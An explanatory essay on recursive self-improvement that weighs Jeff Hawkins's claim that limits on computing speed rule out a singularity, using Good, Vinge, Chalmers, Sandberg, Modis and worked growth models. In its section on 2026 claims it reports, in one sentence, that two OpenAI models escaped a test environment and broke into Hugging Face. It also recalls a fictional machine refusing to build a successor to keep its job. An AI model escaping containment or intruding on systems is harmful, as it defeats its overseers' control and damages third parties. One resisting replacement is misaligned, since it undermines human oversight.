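# Upper limits on computing speed and whether self-improvement can reach a singularity

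## What does it mean for self-improvement to reach a singularity?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves AI systems, which then make further improvements. Since the 1960s some mathematicians and novelists, and recently some heads of AI companies, have expected this process to accelerate, with each generation of machines designing the next one faster. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in AI ability that would result, and "the singularity" usually refers to what the explosion would lead to.

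A common objection, made by the computer designer and brain researcher Jeff Hawkins among others, is that there would be no singularity because computers can only get so big and so fast. Self-improving machines would eventually reach a ceiling, meaning a maximum level of some quantity such as operations per second. Whether this objection works depends largely on what "singularity" means, and people use the word for two different things.

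### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the original argument in three sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
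4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument is weakest around step 3, so "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that surpasses every human designer can improve on human designs, but it may not be able to design something better than itself. Even if it can, its successor may not be able to do the same, and the gains may not stay large from one generation to the next.

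Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment." He also thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no evidence for this guess about how ability grows with hardware. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, but none was.

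Nothing in the five steps becomes infinite. Good concludes only that people end up far behind the machines, and he gives no rate of improvement or final level. Calling the process an explosion doesn't imply that it continues forever, since ordinary explosions stop when the fuel runs out.

### Vinge's word

The term "singularity" became attached to this argument largely through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University. Vinge notes that the mathematician Stan Ulam had earlier reported a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race." Von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, while Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity.

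His reasoning starts from evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran those trials faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. Such machines could also create still more intelligent machines, so each step would take less time than the last.

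Vinge called this a singularity because, once it comes, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He had noticed that fellow science fiction writers kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

### Two meanings

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the technological term to that usage. In this sense, self-improvement reaches a singularity if some quantity grows without limit before a definite date. This is a much stronger condition than fast growth, since a quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially but is still finite on every date.

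Vinge uses "singularity" differently, to mean a change so fast and so large that people can neither foresee nor steer it. His essay describes the event as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and an exponential never reaches infinity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word, also predicts a finite change. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects people to merge with their machines by 2045 and multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold.

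A literal singularity in the mathematical sense probably can't happen. In a half-joking blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fitted curves that reach infinity at a finite date to several measures of AI progress and got a date in 2034. One measure was the number of research papers about emergence, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly in AI systems. As Pedersen points out, that number can't become infinite. The fitted curve must therefore fail by that date, either because something new takes over or because growth levels off.

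The two senses of "singularity" can differ greatly, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a machine's speed doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into twenty-four months, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. If physical limits instead cap the speed at about a million times its starting value, growth ends after twenty doublings. The machine still reaches that cap in just under twenty-four months, but its speed never becomes infinite, so it is correct to say that there is no singularity in the mathematical sense.

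But a month before the end, the machine is only between sixteen and thirty-two times as fast as when it started. The first ten doublings, up to a thousandfold, take all but about seventeen hours of the two years. The other ten, from a thousandfold to a millionfold, happen in those seventeen hours. If speed translated into ability, nobody could foresee or steer what happened on that last day, and the same sentence, "there will be no singularity", would be false in Vinge's sense. Real machines would not follow so neat a schedule, and the mathematics of growth needs more care than this, but the example shows that a ceiling can rule out the first kind of singularity without ruling out the second.

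Vinge's sense has its own difficulty because foresight comes in degrees. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, an early exchange about his essay, one participant argued that people might be to superhuman minds as ants are to people and still predict some of those minds' behaviour correctly. Physical limits are good candidates for such predictions. If a law of physics caps how fast matter can compute, the cap also applies to a superhuman designer, and people can work it out in advance without knowing anything about the designer's thoughts.

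### "We're now, like, in the singularity"

In 2026 several people who run AI companies declared that the singularity had begun, or nearly so. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had come close a year earlier in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity", as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. In December Altman said on another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

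The descriptions of us as past the singularity's horizon, inside it, and then on its eve cannot all fit one event with a date. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggests a reason. Kurzweil's singularity is an unmistakable break, whereas Altman's is a gradual change that begins while daily life still looks normal, so any new AI ability can count as another sign of it. This makes Altman's claim hard to get wrong and, for the same reason, not very informative.

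In December, Altman called for governments to limit how far and how fast recursive self-improvement may go, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future." People would lose that foresight and control in Vinge's singularity. Since Altman wants governments to protect both, he presumably thinks people still have them.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, made the fuller case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so drastically "that it is hard for humans to keep up", and said the year had brought convincing evidence that it had begun. He cited AI contributions to long-open mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed from scratch using AI, and the output of Anthropic's researchers, who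 now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

This is good evidence that some kinds of work have sped up a lot. Clark's company sells the systems, but others can at least check the mathematics. However, "hard to keep up" is a weaker claim than "our models must be discarded". After quoting Vinge's phrase, Clark spent the lecture forecasting the years ahead and telling policymakers how to prepare, which would make little sense if forecasting had already stopped working.

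Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics at the University of Sydney, responded to Altman in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. They wrote that a singularity requires machines that repeatedly improve themselves and exceed human intelligence, and that current systems do neither. A language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it, and making it smarter takes another training run, which humans start.

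The fixed parameters are the weaker half of the objection. Good's machine has to design a better machine, not rewrite itself, and a model with fixed parameters can do that by helping to build its successor. The stronger half is that people still start and direct each round. Riemer and Peter also deny that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This counts against loose talk of AI "overtaking" people, but not against Good's definition, which requires a machine to be better at every intellectual activity and so needs no single scale.

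The current dispute is over the second meaning, and none of these people claims that anything has become infinite or is about to. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across in San Francisco centers on whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion.

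### Measuring computing

Limits on computing speed can be stated in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.7 × 2.4. FLOP measures an amount of computing, as miles measure distance, while FLOP/s is a rate, like miles per hour. Someone with a pocket calculator who did one such operation every second without stopping would do about 32 million in a year. A machine running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, roughly the rate of a single AI chip of the mid-2020s, does in one second what would take that person about 32 million years.

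An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour is one order of magnitude faster than a person walking at 5. Three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand, and ten are a factor of ten billion.

Vinge used the term for a disagreement at a workshop in 1992. Some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, which could make the gap ten orders of magnitude. If computers doubled in power every two years, they would close the first gap in about twenty years and the second in about sixty-six.

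The difference mattered to Vinge because if the gap was ten orders of magnitude, he wrote, hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s, when people failed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would have some very powerful computers but no singularity, and what looked like a golden age would also be the end of progress. Vinge therefore accepted that a ceiling could prevent a singularity even in his own sense. In his scenario, the ceiling is low enough that improvement stalls before machines can take over the design work. A ceiling far above that level would not have the same effect.

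Computing speed can mean either serial speed or throughput. Serial speed is how quickly a computer can do steps that must follow one another, and throughput is the total number of operations it does per second, including those done at the same time. A bakery that buys ten more ovens raises its throughput because it can bake far more loaves in a day, but each loaf still takes forty minutes, so raising its serial speed would require a faster way of baking.

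Good expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does. But the brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, so he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel". He was not certain, because neurons are unreliable and a machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain performs.

A humanlike mind running a million times faster than ours would experience a year of thought in about half a minute. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that superhumanity was only a matter of speed, since a dog's mind running very fast might think for a thousand years without reaching one human insight. "Strong" superhumanity would require a better mind as well as a faster one.

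A limit on FLOP/s doesn't necessarily limit what a computer can achieve, because software can become more efficient. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new program reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, effective compute rises tenfold on the same hardware.

A self-improving system could work on any of three things: its software, the design of its chips, and the number of chips it runs on. The effects multiply:

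effective compute per second = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × software efficiency

Tenfold gains in the number of chips, the performance of each chip and the efficiency of software would together make a thousandfold gain overall. Good's machine that acquires new equipment is an example of the first kind of gain, and Vinge's stalled hardware is a failure of the second. The three also improve at different speeds. A programmer, human or otherwise, can test new software in the time an experiment takes to run, while a new chip design has to be manufactured, and a much larger number of chips requires more factories and power stations. For this reason, the research organisation Forethought treats the three as separate feedback loops, and each could reach its limit at a different time.

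## What did Jeff Hawkins argue?

Jeff Hawkins made his objection in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2008. He had founded the handheld-computer companies Palm and Handspring, and in 2005 he co-founded Numenta, which was trying to build machine intelligence modeled on the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. He expected intelligent machines and was working on them, but he disagreed with other people's predictions about what would happen next.

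The magazine had devoted a special report to the singularity. An advance notice, Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008), described the subject as part of the "wide area of hotly debated theories" between fervent believers and extreme sceptics. Zorpette and Horgan (2008), in *IEEE Special Report*, were sceptical. Glenn Zorpette's introduction repeated the joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks", and the science writer John Horgan called it a religious rather than a scientific vision. Vinge had the last word and stood by his date of 2030. Hawkins wrote a few paragraphs for a feature of short opinions from scientists, engineers and investors.

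Hawkins argued that if the singularity means a time when intelligent machines design intelligent machines so that they become extremely intelligent in a short period, "an exponential increase in intelligence", then "it will never happen." He also disliked the word because it implies something infinite. In physics, he wrote, a singularity is a state where some quantity goes to infinity, such as the curvature of space-time at the centre of a black hole, and nobody can predict what happens there. Limits easily rule out a singularity in this infinite sense, but Hawkins also needed them to rule out the rapid growth in his own definition.

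His three reasons concern the limits of computers, the consumption of resources and the need for training. Any one of them could be right even if the other two were wrong.

### The computer that designs computers

In the passage that people usually quote, which an old version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* reproduces at length, Hawkins uses the analogy of a computer that can design new computers, including their chips and software, that are faster than itself. He argues that this would not lead to infinitely fast computers, or even to computers "faster than anything humans could ever build". Progress might speed up for a while, but "there are limits to how big and fast computers can run", and we would end up in the same place a bit sooner.

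Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Computers have a maximum size and a maximum speed.
2. A computer that designs computers can raise the rate of improvement but not the maximum.
3. Human engineers would eventually reach the same maximum without its help.
4. Its help would save only a little time.
5. So there would be no singularity.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to rule out infinitely fast computers. The claim that the machine's computers would be no faster than anything humans could build also needs premise 3, which Hawkins gives no reason to believe. Human engineers might run out of money or ideas far short of what physics allows, and a better designer might get further. Premise 4 depends on the phrase "a bit faster", but Hawkins doesn't estimate how much faster. If the machine did two centuries of engineering in two years, people would end up in the same place, but much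 sooner. Without premise 4, Vinge's kind of singularity may still be possible even if computing speed has a ceiling.

Hawkins also names limits only on hardware, although his imaginary computer redesigns software as well as chips. "Big and fast" describes how many chips there are and how quickly each one runs. Limits on those do not show how much a better program could get out of the same hardware.

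Wikipedia introduces the passage by saying that Hawkins thought the upper limit was "relatively low". The quoted words contain no figure and no comparison with the brain, but elsewhere in the same statement Hawkins says that people will build machines more intelligent than humans. His upper limit must therefore be above human intelligence, though he doesn't say how far above.

That distance was in dispute elsewhere in the 2008 report. Horgan's essay included a standard estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, based on a quadrillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells) each handling about ten pulses a second. About ten AI chips of the mid-2020s match that raw count. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that he suspected genetic, hormonal and other processes also compute, at scales above and below individual neurons and synapses, which could make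 the true figure many orders of magnitude higher. If Rose is right and hardware stops improving early, machines might hit the ceiling before they match people, much as in Vinge's 1993 scenario of stalled hardware. That would be a much better argument against a singularity than "a bit faster", but Hawkins could not use it because he expected machines to overtake people.

### Exponential growth and resources

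Hawkins argued that nothing can grow exponentially forever, because exponential growth needs "the exponential consumption of resources" (matter, energy and time), and these are limited. He saw no reason why intelligent machines should be an exception, so he concluded that their intelligence cannot keep growing exponentially.

If a machine weighed one kilogram and each generation needed twice as much material as the one before, the machine would outweigh the Earth after 83 doublings. Finding a thousand times more material would allow only ten more doublings, so no plausible discovery about mining or manufacturing would change the result much.

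But the first premise is too strong. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes exponential growth that came largely from making transistors smaller, without doubling the amount of silicon each time. Efficiency also has limits, so this does not make endless growth possible, but computing can grow much further than we would expect from the supply of matter alone.

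Time is an odd item in Hawkins's list, because exponential growth takes the same amount of time for each doubling. If each doubling took exponentially more time, the growth would not be exponential. Perhaps he meant the person-years of research behind each improvement. Those can grow exponentially, but then his argument is about progress becoming harder on the way to the limit.

Several other contributors had doubts about exponentials. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought the idea of a singularity came from extending exponential technological growth to its logical conclusion. The subtitle of his article *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) describes the resulting story as "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Vinge granted that using trends for outright forecasting "is asking for embarrassment", but thought Moore's law could continue for some time if people kept wanting better hardware.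 Gordon Bell, who had designed computers at Digital Equipment Corporation, basically supported the idea of a singularity but had trouble seeing what would let one exponential take over from another.

In 2008, Gordon Moore called himself a sceptic about the singularity, but admitted that he didn't know why he felt that way. He said that human evolution had involved much more than intellect, giving fingers as an example, and that he did not see how machines would match the rest of the body. He did not argue from limits on computing, although he had said in 2005 that Moore's law would not hold indefinitely because of "the nature of exponentials", according to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a student project at Stanford University.

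The student project discusses Hawkins alongside the physicist Theodore Modis, who argued that growth which looks exponential at first often turns out to follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. His examples include world population and oil production. Hawkins's resource argument supports this pattern better than it supports the conclusion that "it will never happen." Anyone worried about losing control of self-improving machines is worried about the steep rise that comes before growth levels off.

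### Experience and training

Hawkins's remaining reason has nothing to do with ceilings. Intelligence, he wrote, is "largely defined by experience and training, not just by brain size or algorithms." The rest of the argument has to be filled in, roughly like this:

1. How intelligent a machine is depends largely on what it has learned.
2. A machine that designs a better machine improves the new machine's brain and algorithms, but the new machine still has to learn.
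3. Learning takes time, and better design cannot remove most of that time.
4. So machines designing machines will not produce extreme intelligence in a short period.

Hawkins probably cared about this reason most. He used the analogy of the self-designing computer to illustrate his complaint that belief in an intelligence explosion rests on "a naive understanding of what intelligence is." In the view he considered naive, intelligence comes with the hardware and the program, so improving them improves intelligence by the same amount. An analogy about computer speed is a strange way to make that point, and as a result, the most quoted part of his statement is the least informative about intelligence.

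The emphasis on learning comes from his theory of the brain, which he set out in the book *A Thousand Brains* (2021). A blogger's notes on the book, *A Thousand Brains and the Minecraft Problem*, explain the theory. The neocortex contains about 150,000 small units called cortical columns, which all work in much the same way and differ mainly in what they are connected to. Each column learns models of things in the world using reference frames, which are something like maps of what is where. These let a person pick up a backpack correctly whichever way it is turned. Many columns model the same object, and they identify it by a kind of vote.

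Premise 2 follows from this theory, which holds that the circuit that does the learning is fairly uniform and that an adult brain is intelligent because of the enormous stock of models it has built up. A machine designer who improved the circuit would get a better learner, but one that had not yet built any models.

Premise 3 is harder to defend, partly because of a point Hawkins had noticed himself. In *On Intelligence* (2004) he discussed what might make intelligent machines disruptive in the long term. *The Future of Intelligence*, a set of university lecture notes on the book, includes speed, capacity and "replicability" in its list. A trained machine can be copied, and each copy starts with everything the original knew, whereas a surgeon's student still needs years of training. The training argument therefore applies to how fast machines acquire new knowledge, and much less to how fast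 they can spread knowledge that one machine already has.

### What Hawkins conceded

The 2008 statement is less dismissive than its most quoted lines. Hawkins expected machines to be creative and to communicate through language, and he thought some would be self-aware. He wrote that people would build machines "more 'intelligent' than humans, and this might happen quickly". He denied only what others expected to follow, writing that there would be "no singularity, no runaway growth in intelligence."

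Hawkins concedes a great deal to Vinge. In 1993 Vinge started from machines more intelligent than people, and most of the consequences he feared came from their existence. Hawkins accepts such machines, and even their fast arrival, but rejects runaway improvement. They therefore disagree about how far and how fast the machines would keep improving after they surpass people, and Hawkins's statement has the fewest details on that point.

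He also predicted, in a line the Stanford project quotes, that "There will be no single godlike intelligent machine." He expected intelligent machines, like computers, to come in many shapes and sizes and work on many different problems. This prediction doesn't follow from any of his three reasons, because many specialised machines could still improve very quickly and a single dominant machine could still reach a limit.

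### Did he change his mind?

Hawkins kept his conclusion in later years but based it more on learning. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) quotes him as saying in December 2014, about reverse engineering the neocortex, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years". The neocortex was still unexplained when those five years ended in 2019.

*A Thousand Brains* argues directly against an intelligence explosion. Hawkins writes that, with few exceptions, learning new ideas and skills requires physically interacting with the world. His example is flying a helicopter, which depends on knowing how small changes in the pilot's movements change the flight, and "the only way to learn these sensory-motor relationships is by practicing." According to a summary by Shortform, a publisher of book guides, the general argument is that however clever an AI becomes, it has to do experiments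 and collect data to learn more, and those go at the pace of the physical world.

This argument gives the reason for premise 3 that the 2008 statement lacked. It is better than the argument about ceilings because it identifies something that would slow machines down long before they reached any maximum speed. How much it slows them depends on what they are trying to learn. Learning to fly a helicopter requires flying one, or at least a good simulation. Recursive self-improvement depends on skill at designing AI systems, and a machine can practise much of that inside a computer, where faster hardware also speeds up practice. Learning to make chips is more like learning to fly a helicopter, because more of the practice involves the physical world.

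In notes on the book, also titled *A Thousand Brains*, a reader records another prediction, that most intelligent machines will be universal, and calls it "dubious". In 2008 Hawkins had expected machines of many shapes and sizes, working on many different problems. The two predictions are compatible if the machines share a general ability to learn and are then trained for different jobs. Universal machines make an intelligence explosion easier to imagine, because they could learn to design AI. But a machine that was better than anyone at designing AI would be enough to start an explosion, even if it was bad at other tasks.

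*Nothing to worry about in AGI* quotes Hawkins telling the podcaster Sam Harris that those who worry about existential threats "don't understand what intelligence is". He had made nearly the same complaint in 2008.

In later interviews, Hawkins discussed what should survive if humanity does not. The introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins*, from August 2021, highlights his proposal to store human knowledge on Earth or in space, where it could outlast civilisation, and to advertise the archive to other intelligent life. The Trajectory's *Jeff Hawkins* discusses an artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, that would preserve this knowledge and "live beyond us". Hawkins plainly does not expect machines to remain limited if he can discuss them as humanity's successors. But reaching that point could take centuries, which is consistent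 with his argument because he only disputed how fast machines would improve.

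## Does a finite ceiling rule out runaway growth?

A finite ceiling rules out infinite computing speed, but Hawkins was wrong to conclude that it also rules out runaway growth. How quickly machines approach the ceiling depends mostly on whether each improvement takes more or less time than the one before, and a distant ceiling may have little effect on those times until machines get close to it.

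### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Let X be the speed of a machine, or any other quantity that grows, and let dX/dt be the rate at which it increases.

A quantity X grows exponentially if dX/dt = rX, where r is a constant, so its rate of increase is proportional to its size. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of a bank account that grows by 1% a year. The account doubles about every 70 years, however large it gets.

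Growth is hyperbolic, in the loose sense that most writers on this subject use, if dX/dt = aX<sup>p</sup> with p greater than 1. Doubling X then more than doubles its rate of increase, so each doubling takes less time than the last, by a factor of 2<sup>1−p</sup>. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that anything growing at least this fast becomes infinite within a time

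T = X₀<sup>1−p</sup> / (a(p − 1)),

where X₀ is the starting value. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, X never becomes infinite on any date.

Growth is logistic if dX/dt = rX(1 − X/K), where K is the ceiling. While X is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth looks exponential. X rises fastest at half the ceiling, then slows and approaches K without reaching it, which gives the graph its S shape. Multiplying the hyperbolic equation by the same bracket also makes the curve level off at K instead of going to infinity.

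Some economists reject equations with p above 1 because they predict infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. Sandberg (2009) replied in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that such an equation can still describe present and near-future growth accurately, until a factor it leaves out becomes dominant. He listed nine meanings of "singularity" and noted that few people, if any, find the one involving infinite progress plausible.

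### A ceiling twenty doublings away

Suppose the ceiling is 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) times today's speed. If every doubling takes a year, the machine reaches the ceiling in 20 years.

Now suppose that each doubling takes 80% as long as the last. The first n doublings take 1 + 0.8 + 0.8<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.8<sup>n−1</sup> = (1 − 0.8<sup>n</sup>)/0.2 years. For 20 doublings, that is about 4.9 years. Without a ceiling, the sum would approach 5 years, at which point the machine's speed would become infinite. The ceiling prevents this, but the machine reaches the ceiling only three weeks before that point.

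If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the last, the total is (1.25<sup>20</sup> − 1)/0.25, or about 343 years. The last doubling alone takes 69 years.

The table shows how long the machine takes to reach ceilings of different heights.

| Each doubling takes | Ceiling at about 1,000 times today's speed | About 1 million times | About 1 billion times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% as long as the last | 4.5 years | 4.9 years | 5.0 years |
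| The same time as the last | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 25% longer than the last | 33 years | 343 years | 3,227 years |

Growth ends at the ceiling, and how soon it gets there depends on the trend in doubling times. For the accelerating machine, raising the ceiling from a million to a billion delays the end of growth by only 19 days. To show that there will be no singularity in Vinge's sense, one therefore needs a reason to think that doublings will get longer or that the ceiling is close.

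The 80% and 25% are invented. The real trend depends on how quickly research gets harder as the easier discoveries run out, compared with how quickly machines get better at it.

### Slowing down near the ceiling

A real machine's improvement would slow gradually near the ceiling rather than continue at full pace and then stop abruptly. Adding the logistic bracket to all three trends models this slowdown. The machine then never quite reaches the ceiling, so it makes more sense to calculate when it reaches half the ceiling and when it reaches 99% of it.

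With one doubling a year, the machine reaches half the ceiling after 20 years instead of 19, and 99% after about 27. The accelerating machine reaches half in 4.95 years and 99% in 5.04, about two weeks after its speed would otherwise have become infinite. The slowing machine takes about 322 years to reach half and 808 to reach 99%. The smooth slowdown strongly affects when a machine gains the last few per cent, but hardly affects the first fifteen doublings.

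The ceiling would also be hard to see coming. Duke University's *The AI Bottle* (2026) applies an example from the physicist Albert Bartlett to AI. Bacteria that double every minute fill a bottle at midnight, yet at 11:55 the bottle is still 97% empty. Similarly, if a machine's speed follows a logistic curve towards a ceiling of a million times its starting speed, the machine is a thousand times faster after ten doublings, but its growth rate has fallen by only 0.1%.

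The logistic equation assumes that progress slows substantially only near the ceiling. The pace might instead be proportional to the number of doublings left, as in a Gompertz curve, so that a machine halfway through its twenty doublings improves at half its original pace. The machine that began at one doubling a year would then need about 60 years to reach half the ceiling, instead of 20. This version of the ceiling argument helps Hawkins most. But with the same slowdown, the accelerating machine would need about 7 years instead of 5, so the underlying trend still matters more.

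### Growth at the speed of light

Over very long periods, physics does dictate a trend. Sandberg's argument goes like this:

1. Growth that needs matter and energy cannot outrun the supply of them.
2. Nothing travels faster than light, so after a time t a civilisation can have reached at most a sphere of radius ct, where c is the speed of light.
3. The volume of that sphere is 4πc<sup>3</sup>t<sup>3</sup>/3, so the supply grows at most in proportion to t<sup>3</sup>.
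4. Every exponential eventually overtakes t<sup>3</sup>.
5. So exponential growth in anything physical must eventually give way to polynomial growth, meaning growth no faster than some fixed power of time.

Sandberg's blog post *Energy requirements of the singularity* extended this to information. The Bekenstein bound limits the information in a region to about 2.6 × 10<sup>43</sup> bits per kilogram of mass per metre of radius. The mass within reach grows as t<sup>3</sup> and the radius as t, so total information grows at most as t<sup>4</sup>, which is still only polynomial. The only exception he could find was a special kind of collapsing universe, which ours doesn't seem to be.

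When something grows as t<sup>3</sup>, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last, because t has to be multiplied by the cube root of 2, about 1.26, each time. Growth at the speed of light therefore looks much like the bottom row of the table.

But this limit takes effect far too late to settle the dispute about self-improvement. Light gets from the Sun to Neptune in about four hours, so a machine that took five years to become a million times faster would get there long before the speed of light restricted its access to matter. Sandberg extrapolates that if electricity use kept doubling every 19.3 years, it would equal all the sunlight that falls on the Earth in about 300 years and the Sun's entire output in 911 years.

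Sandberg did not think he had refuted an intelligence explosion either. He concluded that its energy demand must be finite but is otherwise unknown, because superintelligence might need a huge amount of computation or only a few clever insights. He could imagine small, intense explosions that use up whatever is nearby, or a "quiet singularity" that needs very little energy. He expected current trends in efficiency to reach the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, around 2048. He therefore expected computing to change radically within a few decades.

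Jafari and colleagues try to apply physical limits to AI on a more useful scale. They convert limits on a data centre's power, cooling, memory and data transfer into a maximum rate of processing, and then into a maximum rate of improvement:

rate of improvement ≤ Φ(I) × maximum rate of processing

Here I is the system's capability, and Φ(I) measures how much a system of that capability improves per unit of processing. The paper shows that a cap on processing rules out infinite capability if Φ rises no faster than in proportion to I. If Φ rose faster than that, because more capable systems used each unit of processing much better, capability in this model could become infinite on fixed hardware. Real software presumably has limits too, but we can't infer them from a limit on electricity.

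The paper's standard measure of capability is also a problem. It depends on how close a system's errors are to the lowest level possible, so it has a maximum by definition and could not become infinite on any hardware.

### Chalmers on limits

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers accepted that physics forbids an infinite singularity but thought this made little difference. He started from a "speed explosion" that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described in 1996. Once computers design computers, each doubling of their speed halves the time until the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four. Chalmers added that each generation might also be 10% more intelligent than the last.

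The laws of physics would eventually stop this process. But he argued that it might first push speed and intelligence to their physical limits, and that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. The result would be "similar enough that the name is not altogether inappropriate."

His main argument doesn't require infinitely many generations either. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, on some sensible scale, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough. A ceiling prevents superintelligence only if it stops growth before the 49th generation.

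Chalmers considered several ways that limits could prevent runaway growth. People might already be close to the upper limit of intelligence, but he found this implausible because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the maximum. Energy might also run out, as it does in most natural feedback loops. He expected foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of machines but gave no figures.

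He took diminishing returns more seriously. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are and however much hardware they have. Diminishing returns can therefore cap improvement far below any physical limit.

Chalmers replied that small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who gave us the computer, when an average person would design nothing like it. This is weak evidence, because Turing built on other people's work and plenty of equally clever people have designed nothing comparable. Chalmers has a better fallback argument, which is that even if intelligence levels off early, a large increase in speed would produce some of the same effects.

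### S-curves

Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, called the claim that apparent exponentials turn into S-curves the simplest and most fundamental argument against a singularity. If he had said only that growth must level off eventually, almost nobody would disagree. But Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, also tried to work out how much growth is left:

1. A logistic curve and the matching exponential are almost identical at first. They differ by 15% once the process has reached 13% of its ceiling, and by then people can tell them apart.
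2. So a process that still looks exponential is below about 13% of its ceiling.
3. A process far below 10% of its ceiling cannot yet have had a serious impact on society.
4. So a process that looks exponential and is already having a serious impact is somewhere around 7% to 13% of its ceiling.
5. It can therefore grow by a factor of 14 at most, which is not alarming.

This would be a strong result if step 3 were true. Modis supported step 3 by comparing growth to that of tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat until the seedlings reach about a tenth of their full height. He also gave three examples: American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip. For oil, he dated the start of serious impact to the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses and cumulative production was about 7% of its eventual ceiling. But he chose these starting points by judgement,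 after fitting the curves.

Computing is a counterexample. The processor in IBM's first personal computer, from 1981, had 29,000 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 AI chip, from 2022, has 80 billion. Even if no chip ever has more, the 1981 processor had less than a millionth of the maximum, and the personal computer still had a serious impact on society.

Some of Modis's ceilings were also much too low. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold. The newest chip on his graph, Intel's Poulson, had about 3 billion, and the H100 has around 26 times as many, though it is a different kind of chip. He thought internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it is now above 90%.

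In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis pointed out that an exponential trend predicted major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. Deciding what counts as a milestone takes a lot of judgement, however. His own S-curve puts the next one around 2033, and he suggested that it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The S-curve is therefore compatible with a very eventful next decade.

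Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) replies that every exponential does level off into a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, but that this doesn't tell us when or at what height. People keep predicting the leveling off too early. Forecasters said year after year that the growth of solar power was about to slow, and it continued. United Nations demographers likewise kept predicting that the fall in birth rates was about to slow.

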